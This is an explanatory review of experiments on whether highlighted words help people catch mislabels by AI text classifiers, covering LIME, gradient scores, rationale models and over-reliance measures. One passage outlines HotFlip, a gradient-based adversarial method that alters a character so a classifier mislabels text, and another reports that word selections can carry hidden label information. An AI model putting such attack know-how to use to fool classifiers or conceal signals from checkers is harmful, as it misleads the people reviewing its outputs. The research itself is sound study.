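# Whether highlighted words help people catch errors in AI text classification

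## Checking an AI's label with the help of highlighted words

Text classification is the automatic sorting of texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might label a product review "positive" or "negative", or a comment from a discussion page "toxic" or "not toxic". Classifiers are fast and consistent, but they mislabel some texts, so a person often decides whether to keep the label.

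A highlight is a word or phrase marked in a text to show what counted towards the AI's label. Highlights are meant to help a person check that label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes them as an intuitive way to tie a model's output to particular parts of its input, and lists them as one of three common forms of explanation, along with free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Researchers have been testing whether people who see highlights catch more of the classifier's errors since the late 2010s.

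### One decision

An AI labels this invented beer review positive: "Pours a lovely deep amber and smells of caramel and orange peel. I had high hopes. Then I tasted it: thin, sour, and flat by the second sip." The confidence score under the label is 64%, which is the model's own estimate of the chance that the label is right. If the scores are well calibrated, about 64 of every 100 labels with that score are right. The words "lovely", "caramel" and "high hopes" are highlighted in the review. Software chose them by their attribution scores, which measure how much each word pushed the model towards or away from a label.

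The person now accepts or rejects the label "positive". Anyone who reads to the end will probably reject it, since the drinker didn't enjoy the beer. Someone in a hurry might accept the label after glancing at three positive phrases.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which people classified beer and book reviews with help from an AI called Marvin. The screen showed the review on the left and two buttons, positive and negative, on the right. Marvin hovered over the button it recommended, with its confidence score underneath, and the highlights had the same colour as that button. For one book review, Marvin wrongly recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence. That version of the screen highlighted the most positive sentence and, because confidence was low, the most negative one too. The researchers remark that without the negative highlight,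 participants could easily have stopped at the highlighted opening sentence and missed the unfavourable ending. This is a realistic worry, since people spent around 17 seconds on a review.

Experiments on toxic comments, quiz bowl and reading questions put people in nearly the same position. Quiz bowl is a trivia game in which players hear or read a question word by word, with the hard clues first, and may interrupt when they think they know the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players a computer teammate that displayed its guesses and could also highlight words in the question, so that players could judge whether it was relying on the right keywords. They chose the game partly because computers are good at storing text, such as every poem ever written, while people are good at chaining clues together and seeing through puns. The game also has many players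 who want to win.

Question answering is even closer to the beer review. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), a system answered factual questions from Wikipedia, and each participant accepted or rejected each of 40 answers. Bansal and colleagues also used questions from the American law school admission test, which give a short argument followed by four options, and the AI picks one.

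Results from one task may not carry over to another because the tasks differ. With two labels, rejecting "positive" means choosing "negative", but a quiz player who rejects the computer's guess still has to come up with the answer. Highlights in a beer review mark words the reader can already see, while a Wikipedia passage shown as support can contain a fact the reader didn't know.

### Two expectations about highlights

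Highlighted words are meant to help readers notice when a label is wrong. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, describe the general idea that people who can see more of how a model works will recognise when it is liable to make mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain how this would work for highlights. The reader expects certain words to matter, compares them with the highlighted words, and trusts the label more or less depending on how well they match. A reader who thinks the content words should decide the label ought to trust it less if the highlights fall on commas and words like "the".

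Alternatively, highlights might make almost any label look justified. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that highlighted words in a sentiment task may reassure readers and lead them to trust the AI when it is wrong. This could happen with the invented beer review. "Lovely" and "high hopes" are positive expressions, so a reader who checks them against the label "positive" will find that they fit, but the words that make the label wrong are not highlighted. Mixed texts nearly always contain some support for either label, and they are probably also the texts a classifier is most likely to misclassify.

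Accurate highlights would not remove this problem. If "lovely" pushed the model to a wrong label of "positive", then highlighting "lovely" accurately reports the reason for a bad decision. Sun warns that an explanation can also be readable and persuasive without matching the model's actual decision process, and that it may then give people unjustified confidence. Fok and Weld add that highlights that agree with a reader's intuition can feed confirmation bias, and that the reader may simply explain away highlights that contradict it.

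Highlights could also make readers distrust a correct label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe cases in which the model made a reasonable decision but the highlighted words look random to the reader. So, as Carton and colleagues say, a useful explanation has to let people overturn a model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct decisions.

Participants described both reactions to Bansal and colleagues afterwards. Seventeen said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and one of them wrote that they had become cautious because Marvin "focuses on the wrong points at times". Another 29 said the explanations helped them get through the text faster. Skimming is fine when the highlighted words represent the whole review, but in the beer review above they do not. These are self-reports, so they don't show which habit affected the decisions more.

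### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Telling the two expectations apart requires looking at right and wrong labels separately. The acceptance rate, which is the share of AI labels that people adopt, is therefore calculated once for right labels and once for wrong ones. Accepting a wrong label is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines both terms the same way. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's help.

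The table below uses a case from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) in which the AI is right on seven of ten decisions between two labels and wrong on three. The rows are made up for illustration.

| What the person sees or does | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
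| Highlights added, and they reassure | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Highlights added, and they raise doubt | 5 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Every label judged correctly | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 10 of 10 |

In the first row, the person accepts six right labels and rejects one wrong one, which makes seven right decisions. With reassuring highlights, the person also accepts the one right label they had rejected, but misses the one error they had caught. With highlights that raise doubt, the person catches one more error but rejects one more right label. Team accuracy is 70% in all three rows. An experimenter who reported only that number would conclude that neither kind of highlight had any effect, when they changed people's behaviour in opposite directions.

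An accuracy of 70 per cent is compatible with even wider differences in how many labels a person accepts. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that, when three of ten labels are wrong, a person could reach it by accepting all ten, or by accepting as few as four right ones and catching all three errors. The number of labels accepted is just as uninformative on its own. Someone who accepts seven of the ten may make ten, eight, six or four correct decisions, depending on which seven they accept.

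In the second row, the person accepts every label and gets the same result as the AI alone, so the check takes time but corrects nothing. This is why researchers ask for complementary performance, which Bansal and colleagues define as team accuracy higher than that of the person alone and of the AI alone. If the person in the table would also get seven of ten right unaided, the team needs at least eight. A team can be much more accurate than the unaided person and still be less accurate than the AI alone. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, as Bansal and colleagues summarise it, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

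Schoeffer and colleagues mostly use "over-reliance" to mean accepting more labels in total than the AI gets right. By this definition, someone who accepts six right labels and one wrong one out of the ten does not over-rely, even though they missed an error. Schoeffer and colleagues also use "complementarity" for any case where the team beats the AI, even if it doesn't beat the unaided person. The stricter definitions, which judge reliance label by label and require the team to beat both the AI and the unaided person, fit the question of catching errors better.

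An acceptance rate also doesn't show how much the AI influenced people, because someone who would have called a review positive anyway still counts as accepting the label "positive". One remedy is to ask for a decision before showing the AI's label and another one after, a procedure Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of their 22 experiments. But *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out that AI-assisted labelling in real life commonly shows the AI's recommendation from the start. Bansal, Carton, González and their colleagues all did the same in their experiments. In such experiments, the evidence for an effect of highlights comes from comparing a group that sees them with one that doesn't.

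### Who does the checking

Content moderation is the obvious example. Whether a comment is toxic depends on context and the community's norms, and Carton and colleagues note general scepticism that classifiers could ever fully replace human oversight there. But Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues write in *BiasX* that moderators and toxicity annotators often rely on mental shortcuts, so they miss subtle toxicity and object to harmless comments that look bad.

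Annotators, the people who label texts for research or for training models, increasingly start from a label proposed by a model. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed US regulations, one member of the research team judged whether each of a sample of labels from a language model was right. The annotator accepted the model's label on 97 of the 102 items they could decide. *DOCKET* calls this a verification check because the annotator saw the model's label first. This count alone cannot rule out that the annotator accepted a few labels by relying too much on the model.

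For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), language models proposed topic tags for 257 research papers, and human reviewers checked every tag against the text of the paper it was assigned to. The reviewers also searched each paper for concerns that the proposed tags had missed. Highlighting the words that supported the proposed tags would have helped little with that search.

Most of the experimental evidence, however, comes from crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raees and Papangelis count 20 experiments out of 22 that relied on crowdworkers or other lay people, and about half of the 22 papers acknowledge this as a limitation. Feng and Boyd-Graber are a partial exception, since they recruited quiz bowl enthusiasts as well as Mechanical Turk workers.

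Crowdworkers are a sensible choice for judging beer reviews, which takes no special training, and researchers often reward them for accuracy. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each right decision, plus a bonus that nobody could earn by following the AI blindly. González and colleagues added 15 cents for accepting a right answer and deducted 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. But errors were unusually common in some of these studies. González and colleagues chose questions so that the system was wrong on half of them, and Carton and colleagues did much the same with their comments, whereas the annotator for *DOCKET* disagreed with about one label in twenty. People may well check less carefully when errors are that rare than when every second item is wrong.

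Practitioners can also respond differently from crowdworkers to the same advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with workers from the recruitment site Prolific on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label came alone or with highlights, the tutors under-relied on it more, meaning they made more errors on questions where the AI's suggestion was correct. The two groups did not differ significantly when the label came with a written explanation and no highlights. An acceptance rate measured on crowdworkers may therefore overstate how readily professionals would accept a correct label, at least in a field where they have their own experience.

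## How the highlighted words are chosen

Highlighting usually takes two steps. Software gives each word an attribution score, and a display rule then determines which words to mark. The beer review from the previous section, which praises the look and smell and then calls the beer "thin, sour, and flat", can illustrate both steps.

### Weights of a linear model

The simplest scores come from a linear classifier, which stores a numerical weight for every word in its vocabulary. To label a review, it adds up the weights of the words it finds, plus a constant. It turns the total s into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of zero gives 50%, and anything above zero gives the label "positive". Each word's attribution score is the amount it added to the total.

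The scores below are invented. The constant is zero, and so is the score of every word not listed.

| Word | Score towards "positive" |
|---|---|
| lovely | +1.10 |
| caramel | +0.70 |
| hopes | +0.50 |
| high | +0.40 |
| amber | +0.15 |
| sour | −0.52 |
| thin | −0.80 |
| flat | −0.95 |
| Total | +0.58 |

A total of 0.58 gives the 64% confidence score in the original example. Without "lovely", which describes the beer's colour, the total would be −0.52, the probability of "positive" would fall to 37%, and the label would change.

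Bansal and colleagues used weights like these in a pilot study with 50 beer reviews. Participants were confused when the highlights didn't seem to fit the model's behaviour, and they asked for better ones. Carton and colleagues used the same technique in one version of their toxicity experiment, where it highlighted single words such as "morons" regardless of context. The labels in that experiment came from a different, more complex model, so the highlighted words were not necessarily the ones that led to the label.

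### LIME

A neural network reads words in combination, so it has no fixed weight per word to look up. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates such weights from the outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's answers. For a single review, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the review and delete a random selection of words from each.
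2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give copies that are close to the original more weight than copies that have lost most of their words.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the words still present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

With the invented numbers above, the classifier would return 37% for a copy without "lovely", 82% for a copy without "flat", and 61% for a copy without either. LIME would use thousands of such results to determine that "lovely" raises the probability and "flat" lowers it.

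The fit in step 4 looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a shortened copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain in it. The classifier's answer is f(z), and the linear model's prediction is g(z′), the sum of the weights of the remaining words. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the weight from step 3, where D measures how far the copy is from the original review x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K words because hundreds of weights would be too many for a reader to take in. They pick the K most useful words with a statistical method called Lasso, then compute the weights for only those words. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a fairly large conventional classifier took under three seconds on a laptop.

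In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues applied LIME to RoBERTa, a neural language model they had trained further on reviews. Human judges had ranked this pairing highest among the systems the researchers tried.

LIME's scores are estimates. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is very non-linear even close to the original text, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. The random deletions also introduce error. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the sampling leaves uncertainty that users should not overlook. This probably matters most near the cut-off. If two words have nearly equal scores and only one can be highlighted, a second run of LIME might pick the other.

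### Gradients

Gradient methods avoid the thousands of queries by using the inside of the network. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when an input number changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all words at once. In the method called Input×Gradient, each word enters the network as a list of numbers. The usual version multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results:

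score of word i = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

where xᵢₖ is the k-th number for word i and f is the model's output for the label. For a linear model, this gives exactly the scores in the table. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the gradient describes very small changes and removing a word is a big one.

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, used Input×Gradient to choose which words to highlight in non-disclosure agreements. Participants judged whether a statement agreed with a contract and could see the top 5%, 10% or 20% of the contract's words highlighted.

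*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a way to attack classifiers by using gradients to find a small change to a text, such as a swapped character, that would make the classifier mislabel it. The method estimates the effect of a swap by subtracting the gradient for the old character or word from the gradient for the new one. Computing the effects exactly would mean running the model once for every possible swap, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). The same gradients can also be used to rank words by how strongly the output depends on them. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) used this ranking on quiz bowl questions and highlighted every word with a normalised score above 0.15. The computer updated its guess after every four words, so the highlights could change before the question ended.

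When no word scores highly, highlighting only the words above a threshold can leave a text almost unmarked, while highlighting a fixed percentage of words always marks the same share of the text.

### Selecting words before classifying

All the methods described so far calculate scores after the model has produced its label. The main model in Carton and colleagues' toxicity experiment instead selects its words first. It has two neural networks, trained together. The first selects words from the comment, and the second receives only those words and rates the toxicity from 0 to 1. Training rewards accurate ratings and short selections. It also pushes the first network to select all the toxic content, so that the remaining words look harmless.

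The advantage of this design is that the second network cannot have used a word it never saw. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this guarantee is worth less than it seems, because the first network has read the whole text and may in effect choose a label, then pass on whatever words will produce it. In their example, an imaginary model labels a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. Its first network passes on only the word "nice", and the second can hardly answer anything but "positive". The reader doesn't learn what in the review led the first network to choose that word.

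Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the selection can carry hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to predict a model's label using only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews with two possible labels, it was right 69% of the time for one such model, compared with 50% by chance. They note that the second network could therefore use the positions, but that this doesn't prove it does. Selecting words first can also reduce accuracy. On beer reviews, one model of this type made 38% more errors than a comparable model that used the full text, and a later design made 14% more.

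### Matching a question with a document

The computer teammate in Feng and Boyd-Graber's first quiz bowl experiment worked like a search engine. It looked for the Wikipedia page or old quiz question that best matched the new question, giving more weight to words that are rare in other documents, and answered with the page's title or the old question's answer. The search software marked the most important words in the retrieved text, and a word in the new question was highlighted if it was one of them. For example, the names Kisangani and Lualaba appear in both a question about the Congo River and the text retrieved for it.

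In their 2022 experiment, Feng and Boyd-Graber reversed the order. HotFlip first chose the words in the question, and the software then looked for the same words in similar training questions.

Matching words are easy to check but are weak evidence for the answer, because the search engine retrieves documents that share words with the question, so even a wrong document will have some. An article on a different African river could easily share several place names with the question about the Congo.

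### Quotations by a language model

A general-purpose language model can now follow a written instruction to label a review and quote the words that support the label. This needs no access to the inside of the model and no separate scoring method. But the quotation is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the quoted words influenced the label. The model can also misquote the review. A program can catch this by searching the review for the quotation, or the sentences can be numbered so that the model only has to give the numbers of the supporting ones.

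Sun (2026) warns that explanations can be persuasive without matching the model's decision process, and this warning applies well to the quoted words. A partial test is to delete those words and ask the model for the label again. If the label stays the same, either the quoted words mattered little or the rest of the text was enough without them.

### Support for almost any label

The standard display in the review experiments of Bansal and colleagues was one-sided, marking only the words that counted most toward the label the AI predicted. With four highlights, this rule marks "lovely", "caramel", "high" and "hopes" in the beer review, as in the original example. It leaves out "flat" and "thin" because they count against the label. Ranking words by the size of their scores, regardless of direction, would put those two second and third, ahead of "caramel".

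The four highlighted words add up to 2.70. If the review contained only those words, the model would classify it as positive with 94% confidence, compared with 64% for the full review. A reader who looks mostly at the highlights therefore sees a much more positive review than the one the model classified. If the model had predicted "negative", the rule would have highlighted "flat", "thin" and "sour", which look just as convincing.

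Checking that the highlighted words support the label would not fix this. Jacovi and Goldberg propose such a check to solve the problems with selecting words first. The model labels the full text, a second component picks words, and the model must then give the same label when it sees only those words. This guarantees that the highlights are evidence for the label, though the paper doesn't claim that the highlights cover all the evidence. The four words from the beer review would easily pass this check, and the label would still be wrong. Some of the redesigned highlights also mark words that support the rival label, which is one possible remedy.

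The opposite problem arises with labels that mean something is absent. Carton and colleagues' model tends to select no words when it rates a comment as low in toxicity, so a comment labelled "not toxic" often has no highlights. This makes sense because no particular word makes a comment harmless. But an insult that the model missed also stays unmarked, so the reader has to find it without help.

### Words that count for puzzling reasons

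Even a highlight that correctly marks an influential word can mislead, because it doesn't show why the word counts. In product reviews, "problems" is evidence for a positive label, since satisfied customers write phrases like "without any problems". In reviews of car parts, "fit" is evidence for a negative label, because buyers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't.

In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) asked 300 participants whether particular words pointed to a positive or a negative review, with four words per participant. To choose the words, they trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories, with 200,000 reviews per category, and took the words with the most extreme weights. From these they kept words whose direction a language model judged unclear or got wrong. They also required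 that removing the word made the classifier significantly worse, so the chosen words were not accidents of the training data.

Participants without help got the direction right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. In only 25% of answers, they both got the direction right and accepted that the AI should treat the word as strong evidence. A pie chart of how often the word occurs in positive and negative reviews led to more correct answers, but it didn't make participants find the system more understandable or trustworthy. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or with typical phrases containing the word.

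The 50% doesn't apply to highlighted words in general, because Qu and colleagues deliberately chose puzzling ones. Participants without help also saw each word on its own, whereas someone reading a review with "problems" highlighted can see the "without any" before it. Hardly anyone would be puzzled by "fit" in a review that says the part did not fit. Readers who look beyond the highlighted word can probably work out many of these cases from context.

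Some odd highlights do reveal a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. To a reader who doesn't know the training data, highlights on "Posting" and "problems" both look like mistakes, though only the first should raise suspicion. A reader who rejects the label whenever a highlight looks odd will catch some errors but also reject correct labels.

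Sensible highlights can also accompany a wrong label. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found that highlights could lead people to the relevant part of a contract even when the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who expects a wrong label to come with bad highlights would miss this kind of error.

### Misreading the colours

Some displays shade words by score, with darker colours for higher scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers perceive the scores as displayed. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern in the ratings that the colour didn't explain had to come from the reader or the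 text.

Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise occurred because longer words get a larger patch of colour. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, and so did strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a full stop a 3, although it was coloured red, because they weren't sure why it would be important.

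Word length also affected the ratings in a German study framed as fact checking, and in a third study that used scores from a real model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect again with Wikipedia sentences and another scoring method. The effect on importance ratings is therefore fairly well established. It is less clear whether word length changes how many wrong labels people accept, because the participants never had to accept or reject a label.

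In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried replacing the colours with a small bar for each word, so that long and short words had equal space. This removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions. Adjusting the shades to cancel out the expected misreadings stopped ratings from drifting during the session, but word length still distorted them in a different way.

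## Review sentiment: highlights and acceptance of the AI's label

A reader can misjudge how much a highlighted word mattered and still make the right decision about the label, so researchers also need to measure decisions. Bansal and colleagues did this in experiments with 1,626 participants, in which an AI called Marvin hovered over the button it recommended. The three tasks used beer reviews, book reviews, and questions from the law school admission test (LSAT).

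### Design of the experiments

In most earlier studies of AI explanations, including Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people would have done best by accepting every label. Bansal and colleagues wanted to test explanations where this was not the best strategy, so they chose texts on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
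|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 566 | 552 | 508 |
| Items per participant | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Accuracy of unaided people in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Form of explanation | Highlights | Highlights | Written arguments |
| Pay per right answer | 5 cents | 5 cents | 30 cents |

With an accuracy of 84%, the AI labelled 42 of the 50 reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly. Bansal and colleagues left out reviews that people in a pilot study had found ambiguous, since they could not score a decision without a clear right answer. This was sensible, but the results may not hold for evenly mixed reviews, where one-sided highlights leave out the most.

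Participants joined one of several groups at random, with about 100 people in each. One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's label and confidence score, and a third saw one-sided highlights as well. The remaining groups saw two-sided or adaptive versions. (Bansal and colleagues give 1,626 as the number of people they recruited, but the group sizes only add up if this is the number left after screening.)

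The important comparison is between the second and third groups. Most classifiers can produce a confidence score, and low scores tend to go with errors, so highlights are only worth adding if they help people more than the score alone does. The raw scores here were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them using reviews with known labels.

Before starting, participants had to label at least four of six practice reviews correctly. During the main task, they learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned an extra 50 cents for accuracy above 90%, or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Someone who copied the AI would have gotten 42 answers right and earned $2.10, with no bonus. A participant who accepted every correct label still had to catch four of the eight errors to get the smaller bonus and six to get the larger one.

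### Accuracy with and without highlights

On beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's label and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. With one-sided highlights added, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24).

The experiment was large enough that its non-significant result is unlikely to hide a useful effect. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points. With about 100 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point, which is a quarter of one review out of 50.

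In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and put unaided participants' accuracy on book reviews at 88%, four percentage points above the AI's. Showing participants the AI's label and confidence score raised accuracy to about 90%. Highlights again made no significant difference (p = 0.22), though here the group that saw them did very slightly better.

One reason is probably that the confidence score was already a good guide to the AI's errors. For both kinds of review, seven of the eight wrong labels were among the 25 with the lowest scores. Someone who accepted the 25 most confident beer review labels without reading the reviews would therefore get 24 right. If they then read the other 25 reviews and judged them as accurately as an unaided participant, at 82%, they would get about 20.5 right. That makes 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, the same as the group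 with the label and confidence score.

The exact match is partly luck, since reviews that are hard for the AI are probably harder than average for people too. But some participants did describe such a rule. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 written accounts of how participants had used Marvin. Ninety mentioned the confidence score, and 24 of those described a threshold above which they were more likely to accept the label. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." About the same share mentioned the score with and without explanations, so highlights don't seem to have distracted people from it.

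### Right and wrong labels

On beer reviews, people with one-sided highlights accepted more right labels than the group that saw only the label and confidence score, but they also accepted more wrong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall difference was small. Because the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, a one-point rise in accepting right labels makes up for a rise of about five points in accepting wrong ones.

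When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, participants who saw one-sided highlights made the right decision 5 percentage points more often than those who saw only the label and confidence score. The abstract's general claim that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct, is therefore too broad.

Bansal and colleagues tested differences in overall accuracy but reported no significance test for this split between right and wrong labels. Each task had only eight wrong labels, so 5 points amount to 0.4 of a review per person, and one or two unusual reviews could account for much of the difference between beer and books. The pilot study, in which three groups of 50 people judged beer reviews with help from a simpler classifier, gives the beer result some further support. One-sided highlights again slightly improved decisions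 when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that book participants learned to distrust Marvin because most of its errors on book reviews were obvious to people. In the written accounts, 30% of book participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% of beer participants. One book participant tried to take its advice into account but stopped after two wrong answers. A beer participant, by contrast, got several reviews wrong alone and then followed Marvin every time.

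Distrust of Marvin is an incomplete explanation, because the group without highlights saw the same errors and got the same feedback but caught fewer errors. Perhaps highlights made some errors easier to spot, for example by marking a phrase that plainly did not justify the label. The feedback also makes the experiment unlike most real checking, where nobody immediately tells moderators that they should have rejected a label.

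### Written arguments on the LSAT questions

The LSAT results are not evidence about highlights, although they are often grouped with the review results. LSAT questions test logical reasoning, and marking words in a text doesn't show how one statement contradicts another, so Bansal and colleagues used written arguments of one or two sentences. For the correct options, one of the researchers shortened the explanations in a preparation book. The book didn't explain the other options, so the researchers wrote arguments for those in the same style. Whenever the AI chose a wrong option, participants who saw explanations read an argument for that option written by a researcher.

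Participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were about 20% more accurate, in relative terms, than unaided participants. Adding an argument for the AI's answer brought no significant improvement. As with beer reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This split was not tested either. It is also a less direct measure of acceptance when there are four options, because someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

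In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reused these expert arguments in a study of 80 university students, divided into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten LSAT questions selected by the researchers, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

| What the student saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
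|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's argument | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's own explanation accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Their accuracy was significantly higher than every other group's and exceeded the AI's 60%. This may be because ChatGPT-5 was explaining its own mistaken reasoning, where a careful reader could find the flaw, whereas Bansal and colleagues set out to write a good argument for each wrong option. But the groups were small, and Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrected errors as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

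In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that other explanations by language models made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, while accuracy barely changed. It seems that written arguments can increase or reduce reliance, depending on the task and the argument's content.

### Skimming and checking

Participants' written accounts may explain the result on beer reviews. More participants said they had used explanations for speed than for checking the AI's reasoning. Among those who said they had used the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews had used them to get through the text faster.

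Someone who skims sees mostly words that support the label, so skimming should make people accept more labels, both right and wrong, as on beer reviews. Checking should make them accept fewer wrong ones.

The accounts fit this mechanism but can't confirm it, because they don't link each person's habit to the labels that person accepted. Also, slightly more book participants than beer participants reported skimming, even though the book participants were the ones who caught more errors with highlights. Bansal and colleagues did not examine whether highlights made people faster.

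### Film reviews without a visible label

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how quickly crowdworkers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some of the workers saw three highlighted words in each review. They never saw the model's label and did not know there was a model. The sample contained 1,024 reviews of 400 to 1,000 characters, and nine workers judged each one.

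The highlights came either from LIME or from a method that Schmidt and Biessmann call COVAR, which measures how strongly a word's presence is associated with a label across many reviews. A word scores highly for "positive" if it appears mainly in reviews that the model labels positive. The highlights from both methods were one-sided.

| | Accuracy | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.0% | 8.9 seconds |
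| LIME highlights | 81.7% | 7.2 seconds |
| COVAR highlights | 84.5% | 6.7 seconds |

The improvements in accuracy and speed were both statistically significant, but people would have become more accurate simply by following the label that the highlights implied. Three highlighted positive words reveal the label "positive" almost as clearly as displaying it would, and this model was right on about 87% of reviews in the full test set, well above the workers' 78%. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict those of Bansal and colleagues, though they appear to. The study is good evidence that highlights can convey a model's label and save time, but it doesn't show that they help people notice when the label is wrong.

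Schmidt and Biessmann also calculated a "trust coefficient", which supports this reading:

trust coefficient = I(answers; model's labels) / I(answers; true labels)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about another. A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers share more information with the model's predictions than with the true labels. (Schmidt and Biessmann also meant the coefficient to reflect decision time, but they divide both quantities by the same average time, which cancels out.) The coefficient was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR. So the COVAR highlights, which improved accuracy most, also led people to repeat some of the model's mistakes.

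The same researchers ran a second task in which workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories. Highlights raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 64.5% with LIME and 65.9% with COVAR, while the trust coefficient stayed just below 1. Highlights that help people therefore don't always make them copy the model's errors, even on closely related tasks. In a separate test, workers were slightly worse at reproducing the model's labels with randomly chosen highlights than with none, so the benefit evidently came from the choice of words and not just from highlighting itself.

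### Film reviews with a visible label

*Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2020) reports a follow-up experiment in which some participants also saw the AI's label. 248 crowdworkers judged 50 film reviews, and the AI classified 80% of them correctly. Earlier workers had been right on 75% to 80% of similar reviews, so the AI and the people were again close in accuracy. One group saw only the text, another also saw the AI's label and three highlighted words, and a third saw all of this plus the confidence score. Nobody got feedback on their answers.

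Both groups with AI help agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without help, but they were no more accurate. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Schmidt and Biessmann tested the AI's right and wrong labels separately. The groups with help made significantly worse decisions when the AI was wrong, and the help had no significant effect when it was right. This is the clearest statistical evidence of over-reliance in these review experiments.

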